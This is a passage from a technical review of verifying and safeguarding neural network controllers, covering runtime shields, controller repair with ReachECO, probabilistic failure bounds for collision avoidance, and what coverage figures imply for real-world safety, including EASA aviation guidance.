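| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The map removed about 65% of the shield calls in Particle World and 76% in Mapless Navigation, averaged over the five controllers. Results in Mapless Navigation varied widely, with three controllers calling the shield on less than 4% of steps and two on more than half. Looking up the current box also takes time. One controller called the shield on only 1.3% of steps, but its episodes still took 1.6 times as much computation as without a shield. Computing the map for one Particle World controller took about two hours on a cluster with 160 processors.

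In principle, the combined system satisfies the property at every input, because the verifier has proved that the network's action satisfies it in the safe boxes and the shield corrects the action elsewhere. This assumes that the verifier is sound, that the property describes the machine's motion correctly, and that the shield always has a safe action available. The last assumption is easy to meet in Particle World, where the agent has no momentum and so can always take a step shorter than the distance to the obstacle. For a car, the property would have to keep the vehicle within the recoverable states.

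The guarantee in the experiments was weaker than this. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the boxes labelled safe there have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee. An obstacle can also fit between two lidar beams, so the robot can satisfy every property and still collide. According to the appendix, an unsafe action typically counted as a violation only if it won by a given margin, so a box where an unsafe action wins narrowly could pass. The printed procedure relabels a box as unsafe only if Marabou finds a counterexample, but it should also do so when Marabou reaches its three-hour limit.

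### Shielding controllers that are too large to verify

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the method to robots that use large vision and language models, which no verifier can handle. In its system, FEARL, the large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these numbers with the safety sensor readings and chooses the action. The verifier checks only the small network, for every value the large model's output can take in its range. A safe result therefore still applies even if the large model misreads the image.

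| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, two dimensions | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No controller violated its safety properties in testing with the shield, while up to 2.7% of episodes contained a violation without it. The shield reduced success rates only slightly, except for the SmolVLA controller, whose rate fell by 12 percentage points. That controller had the larger certified share of the two indoor ones but needed about nine times as many corrections as the other, so the certified share is a poor guide to how much a shield will interfere. Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a limit on how often the robot leaves the certified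 region, but the limit is loose when the robot spends most of its time in a few kinds of state. For example, if the robot visits its most common states ten times as often as uniform sampling would, an uncertified share of 8.8% guarantees only that it is outside the certified region at most 88% of the time.

The team also tested a version on a real robot. It never collided in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of episodes without it. It succeeded in 61.1% of episodes either way. This is encouraging, but 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%. The certificate for this robot was also weaker, because ε-ProVe drew only 100 samples per box instead of 3,500. By the 3/n rule, 100 successes limit the unsafe share of a box to about 3%, so the paper's figure of 0.5% looks too low.

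### Other fallbacks

When a network imitates a known rule, the system can use the rule itself wherever the two disagree. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems, whose networks compress large lookup tables. The paper compares each network with its table at every grid point and finds that they agree at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The finished system stores the exceptions in a small table and checks it first, so its advice always matches the original table on the grid.

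The guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so any collision that the table's advice would cause can still happen. It also covers only grid points, and the system rounds every other state to the nearest grid point. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole boxes.

The exceptions also take up a lot of memory. In the vertical system, the small table holds 2.23% of the points but takes up 99.4% of the system's 223 MiB. Since the system rounds to the grid anyway, a plain array with one byte per point would need about 35 MiB. For the horizontal system, the array would need 2 MiB instead of the current 5 MiB. The networks would have to use less memory than these arrays to be worth using, although the tables for the full collision avoidance systems are much larger.

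Every fallback proof relies on a model of the physics, and a program can check that model while the machine runs. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, compare each observed movement with what the verified model allows. As long as the two match, the controller may choose only actions that the proof covers. In a simulated cruise control task, a controller trained this way never crashed from any of about 12,800 starting states, while one trained without the restriction crashed from about 82% of them. But the restricted controller was far too cautious and lost track of the lead car from 96% of those states.

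Fulton and Platzer then added random jumps in position that the model did not allow for. The restricted controller now crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained. The monitor can detect a jump only after it has happened, and by then the car may be too close to stop.

### Repairing the controller with ReachECO

An engineer can also correct the controller before use, so that it needs no shield. One way is to retrain it on counterexamples, but this changes weights that affect many states at once. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead change the controller's action only in selected parts of the state space (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*).

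The ReachECO method works on controllers that take the same action throughout each cell of a grid, as Trainify's do. The controllers in the experiments are networks of small lookup tables, which are trained by gradient descent and which engineers can build directly as digital circuits. A repair changes the action in certain cells by adding a correction to the controller's output whenever the state is in one of them.

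The repair proceeds as follows:

1. A forward analysis computes the reachable boxes step by step until one of them may lead to an unsafe state, or to a state already known to be losing.
2. A search tries other actions from that box. An action is acceptable only if every box it may lead to also has a safe action, and so on up to the step where the failure occurred.
3. If no action is acceptable, the search goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
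4. A solver chooses one action per cell so that all the repairs work together, and tries to stay close to the original controller. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, the search goes back further to find an alternative.
5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Suppose the car acts once a second, starts 62 metres behind the lead car and closes at 20 metres per second. The controller coasts, so the gap is 42 metres after one second, 22 after two and 2 after three, and the car crashes during the fourth. Full braking at 2 metres is too late, so a method that blocked only the last action before the crash would not prevent it. Full braking at 22 metres only delays the crash. At 42 metres, it stops the gap from shrinking while 2 metres remain, so ReachECO would change the action there.

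Kresse and colleagues prove three results about the procedure:

- Soundness: if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the horizon. If the reachable set at some step also contains the next one, this holds for all time.
- Termination: ReachECO always stops, with either a repaired controller or the answer "unknown". This requires finitely many cells and actions, a finite horizon, and a solver that finds a combination of repairs whenever one exists.
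- Relative completeness: if some controller on the same grid is safe and the verifier's own bounds are tight enough to show it, ReachECO finds a safe controller, provided that its search tries the necessary actions.

The last result doesn't cover repairs that need a finer grid or tighter bounds, so a task marked "unknown" may still be possible. Soundness also depends on the physics model, as in every closed-loop proof.

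### Results in cruise control and docking

In the cruise control task, a car approaches a lead car that drives at constant speed. The starting set covers about 96% of the approaching states within 100 metres from which the car can still avoid a collision. Before repair, five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. After repair, ReachECO certified all five as safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Making the controllers safer also raised their reward because each crash carried a 2,000-point penalty. Repair could lower the reward in a task where risky actions earn more.

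The next table compares ReachECO with retraining on the verifier's counterexamples. All three methods had access to the exact losing set and produced a proof. The controller's output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Time | States with a changed action | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Retraining the same controllers | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Retraining a ReLU network | 29 min | 48% | 0.036 |

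ReachECO changed far fewer states. The average change was no smaller than for the retrained ReLU network, but that network was safer to begin with. With only collisions specified as unsafe and full braking as the only repair, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13% of states. A retraining method without access to the losing set certified none of its controllers, and each still crashed in some runs that started near the losing set.

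The car in this task can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and its state has only two variables. The docking task is harder because its state has four variables and the proof has to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. The task's starting set contains the whole starting set of the competition's docking benchmark. No tool in the 2025 competition could fully certify that benchmark, but it uses a different controller.

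ReachECO certified all three docking controllers until they reached the target, in 15 to 65 minutes each. The first had been safe in every sampled run but needed changes in five cells. The second needed none. The third broke the speed limit in 24% of sampled runs from the starting set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells. Those cells make up less than a thousandth of a percent of the grid, but the correction circuit is nearly as large as the original controller.

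### Car2D: a rare failure or a cautious verifier

In the third task, Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the forward analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of about 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Sampled runs almost never visit some of the changed cells.

One explanation is that the controller does crash in rare cases. A thousand successful runs limit the failure rate only to about 0.3%, and the ACAS Xu collisions described earlier show how easily samples can miss a dangerous region. The other explanation is that the controller never crashes and the computed boxes were too large. ReachECO encloses the reachable states in plain boxes at every step, which adds states that the car never reaches. It rules out some false alarms by recomputing a suspicious step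 with finer time intervals and without merging boxes. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct, and the answer may differ between cells.

ReachECO records which earlier boxes led to each failing box, so an engineer could trace a failure back to a small part of the starting set and run millions of simulations from there. A crash would prove that the failure was real. If no simulation crashed, the engineer could split the boxes further and check whether the overlap with the obstacle disappears. Bak and Tran used a similar approach on ACAS Xu. When their proof failed, they refined the analysis until they found collisions in the original system.

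The repaired controller is proved safe under either explanation, but the explanations differ on whether the original was safe. If the failure was real, 1,000 test runs were too few to find it, and the repair prevents crashes. If it was a false alarm, the original was already safe, and the repair changed some harmless steering only so that the proof would succeed. Altering 39 cells is a small change to make for a proof, but a less precise verifier might lead to thousands of unnecessary changes, which together could make the driving worse.

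### Narrowing the permitted region

The simplest response is to use the controller only where the proof holds. The second docking controller, for example, broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs from a circle 130 metres around the target, but in none from the smaller starting set. ReachECO certified it for that set without changing anything. The controller can still fail from states outside the set, so the operator has to make sure the spacecraft never starts a docking run there.

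A simple rule for the permitted region usually excludes some safe states. The gently braking car from earlier is safe from 62.5% of the box of gaps and closing speeds. If the operator lets the controller take over only when the gap is at least 33 metres and the closing speed is at most 16 metres per second, every permitted start is safe, but these starts make up only 36% of the box. A curved limit that follows the car's actual braking distance would keep the full 62.5%, and a computer could check it easily.

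The restriction must also hold for as long as the proof requires. If the proof covers whole runs from a set of starting states, the operator needs to check only the starting state, provided the model remains accurate. If the lead car brakes suddenly, the gap may shrink in a way the proof did not allow for, and the operator then needs a fallback despite the restriction. Wu and colleagues avoided a restriction by training separate controllers for the starting regions where verification had failed.

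### Choosing between them

| Response | Cost before use | Cost in use | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime fallback | a map of safe regions and a verified shield or backup controller | a check at every step, and some lost performance | the network's own actions outside the proved regions |
| Repair | repeated verification and search | a larger controller, and changed behaviour in some cells | runs from outside the starting set |
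| Narrower region | little, once a partial proof exists | lost uses of the machine | everything outside the permitted region |

Repair is the most attractive of these when it works, because the repaired controller needs no extra decisions while it runs. So far it has worked only on grid-based controllers with two to four state variables. A shield can protect a much larger controller, as FEARL shows, but only against dangers that can be defined by a few sensor readings. FEARL's current safety sensors can't support a rule against putting a glass too close to the edge of a table, for example.

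Faulty sensors can make all of these methods fail. If the car measures a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 40, the monitor may leave the shield off, the repaired controller may look up the wrong cell, and the operator may permit a start that the proof does not cover. An engineer can allow for a known error by adding a margin, such as treating every measured gap as 5 metres shorter. The shield then runs more often, or the permitted region shrinks.

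## What a coverage figure says about safety in use

Suppose that a verifier has proved a drone controller safe on 99.9% of its input space. It is tempting to conclude that the drone is safe to fly, but that conclusion needs four more premises:

- The drone spends about 99.9% of its time in the proved part of the space.
- If nearly every decision is safe, nearly every mission is safe.
- The real drone and its surroundings behave like the model in the proof.
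- The property rules out everything that the operator would call a failure.

If a proof covers whole runs from every starting state, we don't need to know how often the drone visits each state or how its decisions combine over a run. But the proof still depends on the model and the property just as much as a partial proof does.

### How often the machine meets unproved states

Measuring coverage as a share of the box's volume assumes that all states in the box are equally likely. But a real drone visits some states constantly and others never, and, as Marzari and colleagues stress, its controller largely determines which.

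Suppose the drone is at most M times as likely to be in any part of the space as a uniform random sample would be. Then

share of time in unproved states ≤ M × unproved share of the volume

Suppose a drone is at most M times as likely to be in any given region of the state space as a state picked uniformly at random. If M is 10 and 0.1% of the space is unproved, the drone spends at most 1% of its time in unproved states. But M can be enormous when there are many variables. A drone with 12 state variables that mostly hovers might stay within a tenth of each variable's range, a region that makes up 10⁻¹² of the space. The unproved 0.1% is a billion times larger than that region, so it could contain every state the drone ever visits.

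Unproved states can cluster where a machine is likely to operate. In the braking example, many of them lay along the border between safe and unsafe states, and a reward for speed tends to push a machine towards that border. A coverage figure can also understate safety in use, because the box includes states that ordinary traffic rarely produces, such as a car 5 metres behind another and closing at 30 metres per second.

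A run also passes through many states, so the share of runs that enter a small region can be larger than the region's share of the space. In the collision avoidance experiment by Genin and colleagues, the critical states filled 0.8% of the space, but 9.9% of the sampled scenarios entered at least one of them.

An engineer can weight each region by how often the machine visits it, which means recording many runs and counting how many enter an unproved box. If only 3 in 100,000 do, the unproved share of the volume hardly matters. Counting runs is better than counting steps, because the steps of one run resemble one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent steps. The result has a sampling error and applies only to the controller and conditions tested. Retraining the controller, adding a shield or changing the route changes which states occur, so the engineer has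 to measure again.

### A bound on the probability of failure

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that the closed loop fails. It studies VerticalCAS, an open-source system that gives pilots one of nine vertical advisories and uses a separate network for each possible previous advisory. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

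Ordinary reachability analysis classes a system as unsafe if any permitted sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely that sequence is. Katz and colleagues instead gave each acceleration a probability. In their model, the intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravity or keeps its speed each second, with equal probability. The pilot responds to each advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

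The calculation works on cells of the state space:

1. A verifier finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. Every cell that overlaps a near collision gets a failure probability of 1.
3. For every other cell, the program assumes the worst of the possible advisories and, for each random outcome, the worst cell that the aircraft could reach.
4. The program repeats this until the values settle, and splits cells whose possible next cells have very different values.

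As a formula, the third step is

P(cell) = max over advisories of Σ pᵢ × (largest P among the next cells for outcome i)

Suppose an advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst next cells for these outcomes have failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The weighted sum is 0.045. If the network might also give another advisory in the same cell, and the sum for that one is 0.08, the cell gets the larger value, 0.08. Using the worst next cells and the worst advisory can only raise the result, so it is an upper bound on the true failure probability in the model.

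Without the splits in the fourth step, the bound for an intruder descending at 90 feet per second was 1, which guarantees nothing. The splits lowered it to 0.0305. Katz and colleagues lowered it further, to 0.0268, by also splitting cells where the possible advisories have very different failure probabilities. The full calculation took about ten days and proved that the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605 from any starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

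This bound holds for the worst starting state, so it doesn't require knowing how often each state occurs. It also covers the whole encounter instead of a single decision. A bound of 6% is high for a safety system, partly because the model assumes such poor pilots.

The result depends on an assumption about how aircraft move, and this assumption is doubtful because the model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last. An intruder that accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity for ten seconds adds about 2,400 feet per minute to its climb rate. This is an ordinary manoeuvre for an airliner, but the model gives ten such draws in a row a probability of 1 in 59,000. A pilot who misunderstands an advisory will probably also keep going the wrong way for several seconds, but the model gives five wrong seconds in a row a probability of 1 in 3,125. The true probability of a near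 collision could therefore be higher than the bound.

### Safe steps and safe missions

Suppose a mission has 500 steps and each is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that the whole mission is free of failure is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So 39% of missions contain a failure, although 99.9% of steps are safe. For 99.9% of missions to contain no failure, each step would have to be safe with a probability of about 0.999998.

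The steps of a closed loop are not independent, however. Each state largely determines the next, so a drone in a region where its controller fails is probably still there a fiftieth of a second later. Failures therefore come in clusters, and the share of missions without a failure depends on how they cluster. If one step in 1,000 fails, missions have an average of 0.5 failing steps each. At one extreme, one mission in 1,000 fails at every step and the other 99.9% are free of failure. At the other, no mission has more than one failing step, and half of all missions contain a failure. The same failure rate per step is thus compatible with anything from 50% to 99.9% of missions being free of failure, and the 61% calculated for independent steps is not the worst case.

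Mission outcomes can also be correlated. A delivery drone that flies the same route every day encounters nearly the same states each time. If some of those states lie in a region where the controller fails, most of the drone's missions may fail, while a drone on another route never has a problem.

Unsafe decisions and accidents also don't always occur together. The lidar robot in the first section obeyed its rule at every step and still hit a pillar. In other cases the controller makes an unsafe decision but corrects it at the next step, so no accident happens.

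Coverage is best measured over starting states instead of decisions. If a closed-loop proof covers 99.9% of the starting states, every run from those states is safe up to the proof's time horizon, and there is no need to multiply probabilities across decisions. Wu and colleagues report certified coverage of this kind, but their proofs cover only the start of each episode, so the operator must rely on simulations for the remaining steps.

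### A verified race car and its reflective walls

Every closed-loop proof is about a model, and the real machine can behave differently, as *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) shows. The researchers trained 12 networks to steer a small racing car through a hallway using 21 lidar rays. They tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, including through a right-angle turn, and succeeded for ten of the networks.

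Each network then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions. The main difference was that the real hallway had reflective surfaces. When a laser ray bounces off one of these, the sensor reports that there is no obstacle in that direction, and the model did not include this fault. The team did ten runs per network with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unchanged. DDPG and TD3 are the two reinforcement learning algorithms that they used for training:

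| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 trained with DDPG, not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 6 trained with TD3, verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The ten verified networks had proofs for the whole starting set, yet they crashed in 10% of runs with the surfaces covered and 36% of runs in the unchanged hallway. In the unchanged hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten of its runs, while a network that the team could not verify had eight safe runs.

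The results of Ivanov and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. With the surfaces covered, the model was fairly accurate and all the networks drove well, including the two without a proof. With the surfaces uncovered, a network's training algorithm predicted its safety much better than whether it had been verified. Among the networks trained with DDPG, the verified ones were safe in 35% of runs and the others in 40%, which is no real difference with so few runs.

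How easily a network could be verified may be more informative. Seven of the ten verified networks could be verified using starting pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and these networks were safe in 74% of runs in the unchanged hallway. The three that needed narrower pieces were safe in 40%. Needing narrower pieces suggests that a network reacts more strongly to small changes in its input, which would also make it more sensitive to faulty readings. But six of the seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm may explain this difference as well.

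The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. Two fragile networks were then safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two sturdier ones in 75% and 83%. In the real hallway, these networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. Engineers can therefore add a known fault to the model so that verification covers it. However, the team could not train a network that coped with the missing rays, and no one can add a fault that they have not yet discovered.

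### Images that a generator can produce

When a controller takes camera images as input, it is hard even to define the input set, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by training a second network to produce the images.

The controller steers a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. It estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image taken by a camera on the wing. A simple formula then computes the steering angle from these estimates. The generator takes a position, a heading error and two extra numbers, and produces a matching image. The last two numbers represent other variations, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator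 to the controller gives a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128, which a verifier can handle.

The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is small enough. From heading errors of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results cover all the images the generator can produce, but no others.

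This is an extreme case of volume being the wrong measure. A generator with 4 inputs can produce at most a four-dimensional set of images, which has no volume in a 128-dimensional space. The certified coverage is therefore exactly 0% of all possible images. But nearly all possible images look like random noise, which the camera would never produce. The certificate's relevance to safety in use depends on whether the images the camera does produce belong to the generator's set.

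Katz and colleagues used a recall metric to measure how well the generator covers the training images. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce, and recall is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. (Changing one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.) Using this metric, they found a poor version of the generator, which seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A less varied generator makes the proof easier, so an engineer who looked only at the verification result might prefer the worse generator.

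High recall still leaves two gaps. The first is that the proof does not cover a real image that is close but not identical to a generated one, and the controller might react to the small difference. An engineer could close this gap by also proving the property for every image within a given distance of the generated ones. The second gap, which is harder to close, is the narrow range of the training images. All 10,000 came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator, so even perfect recall would give no evidence about how the controller behaves in rain, in darkness or at another airport.

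### Bounding the error instead of describing the images

In November 2025, Lin, Pinto and Bansal took a different approach to the taxiing problem in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They assume that the estimates of position and heading may be wrong by any amount up to a limit, at every moment and in the worst direction, and they don't describe the images. They then solve an equation backwards in time to find the states from which such errors could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. They solve it numerically on a grid, so a strict proof would also have to bound the numerical error.

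The limits come from the network's errors on test images. An aircraft that starts on the centre line is safe with limits wide enough to contain 99.68% of those errors. With limits that contain 99.7%, the steering formula fails with its two original constants but works with some other values.

The 99.68% is not the probability that a run is safe. If the system used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the limits. Most of those runs might still be safe, because the analysis assumes the worst permitted error at every moment and a single large error may do little harm. But consecutive images look alike, so large errors probably come several in a row.

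This approach leaves a premise that is easier to test. An engineer can drive along a real runway and measure whether the errors stay within the limits. It is much harder to test whether a generator can produce every plausible image.

If a closed-loop proof covers the whole mission, the remaining risk has a simple bound:

probability of failure ≤ probability of starting outside the proved set + probability of breaking an assumption of the proof

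A full proof removes only the part of the failure bound that comes from runs starting outside the proved set. Suppose one run in 1,000 starts outside that set and one in 100 breaks an assumption, for example because of a sensor fault. Raising coverage to 100% then lowers the bound from 1.1% to 1%, so the engineer would do better to work on the sensor.

### What the property leaves out

The taxiing controller has to keep the aircraft on the runway and move it toward the centre line. It estimates only the aircraft's position and heading, so it could satisfy both properties while driving the aircraft into a parked vehicle. The position is also that of a single point on the aircraft, and a wheel can leave the runway before that point does.

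The VerticalCAS property covers only near collisions. It places no limit on unnecessary alerts, although the designers penalised them in the reward. A system that gave constant alerts might have a low calculated probability of collision, but pilots would probably start to ignore it. A gap in the property can therefore also make the model's assumption about how pilots respond false.

Engineers can verify more properties, which helps with every danger that somebody has thought of. But a verifier can't identify the properties that are missing. People have to find those through accident reports, expert review and trials with the real machine.

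### Coverage in European aviation guidance

Aviation regulators also ask about coverage, but they usually mean coverage by data and tests. A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires an applicant to define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the machine learning component is meant to work, with a range for each parameter. The data for training and testing must be complete and representative of that domain. EASA also expects experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and the relations between them are correct and complete. A coverage figure cannot show whether the input region it is measured over is the right one.

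In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) quote guidance that asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", where ODD stands for operational design domain. The guidance also requires "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but they note that it does not settle how to demonstrate this. Completeness and representativeness can conflict, because complete data include regions that aircraft hardly ever visit, while representative data follow actual use. A test set that meets both requirements therefore does not rely solely on how much of the ODD it covers or on how often conditions occur in use.

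Stefani and colleagues propose a way to measure completeness. They divide the domain into bins and count a bin as covered if at least one test falls inside it. They tried this on VerticalCAS with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations:

| | All bins | Bins judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bins | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered by the data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

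Nearly two million rows of simulation data filled less than 4% of the bins, because the simulations repeated the same few situations. Coverage of this kind also does not depend on whether the tests pass, so a system that failed every test could reach 100%. Stefani and colleagues accept this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

There is a stronger objection to their choice of bins. They ignore the previous advisory to keep the number of bins manageable, but VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory. A single test can therefore mark a bin as covered when eight of the nine networks have never run there. They also exclude encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, because they consider them non-critical. But a system can turn an aircraft back into the intruder's path, as in one of Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu collisions. A test set without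 diverging encounters could miss the vertical version of that failure.

EASA's rules are still developing. The 2024 paper did not cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that covers both reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present, and took comments until August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. Under that principle, a coverage figure good enough for an advisory tool may be too low for a controller that flies the aircraft.

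### Hostile opponents and random disturbances

How much a small failing region matters depends on how the system comes to enter it. Suppose a collision avoidance system fails from 0.1% of starting states. One encounter in 1,000 goes wrong if encounters are spread evenly over the space, but a hostile pilot who knows where the region is can make every encounter fail.

An opponent may not need long to find the region. With a copy of the controller and a simulator that tests a million states per second, a random search would find a region that fills a billionth of the space in about 17 minutes on average. Bak and Tran's backward search usually found an ACAS Xu collision in under a minute. Coverage below 100% therefore offers little protection against an opponent who can choose the state, unless something keeps the machine out of the unproved part or takes over there.

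The same distinction applies to disturbances. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues studied a lunar rover that drives in the dark, so the possible error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 metres in each direction every second. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, and more runs would hardly have helped, because the estimates had settled after the first 1,000. Random errors mostly cancel out, while in the worst case they all push the same way. If a run contains 50 independent errors, each equally likely to push left or right, they all push left about once in 10¹⁵ runs.

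If a rover's errors are purely random, the simulations better predict how often it will crash, and the worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. But even without an adversary, a camera knocked slightly out of position shifts every estimate in the same direction. The worst-case analysis covers that fault as long as the error stays within the analysis's assumed limits.

The next table assumes that the model and the property are right:

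| Situation | Universal proof | Certified share | Sampled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile opponent | enough | enough only if the machine stays in the proved part | not enough |
| Persistent error of unknown direction | enough | enough if runs rarely leave the proved part | enough only if the samples include such errors |
| Random disturbances, rare failures acceptable | more than necessary | enough if runs rarely leave the proved part | enough if the samples match actual use |
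| Random disturbances, failures almost never acceptable | enough | enough with a verified fallback | enough only with a huge number of samples |

In the last case, the number of samples soon becomes impractical for real machines. By the 3/n rule, an engineer needs about three billion missions without a failure to show that fewer than one in a billion fails. A simulator might run that many, but its errors would then matter far more than the sampling error. The verified race cars never came near a wall in their model, but a few mirror-like surfaces made them crash in a third of their real runs.
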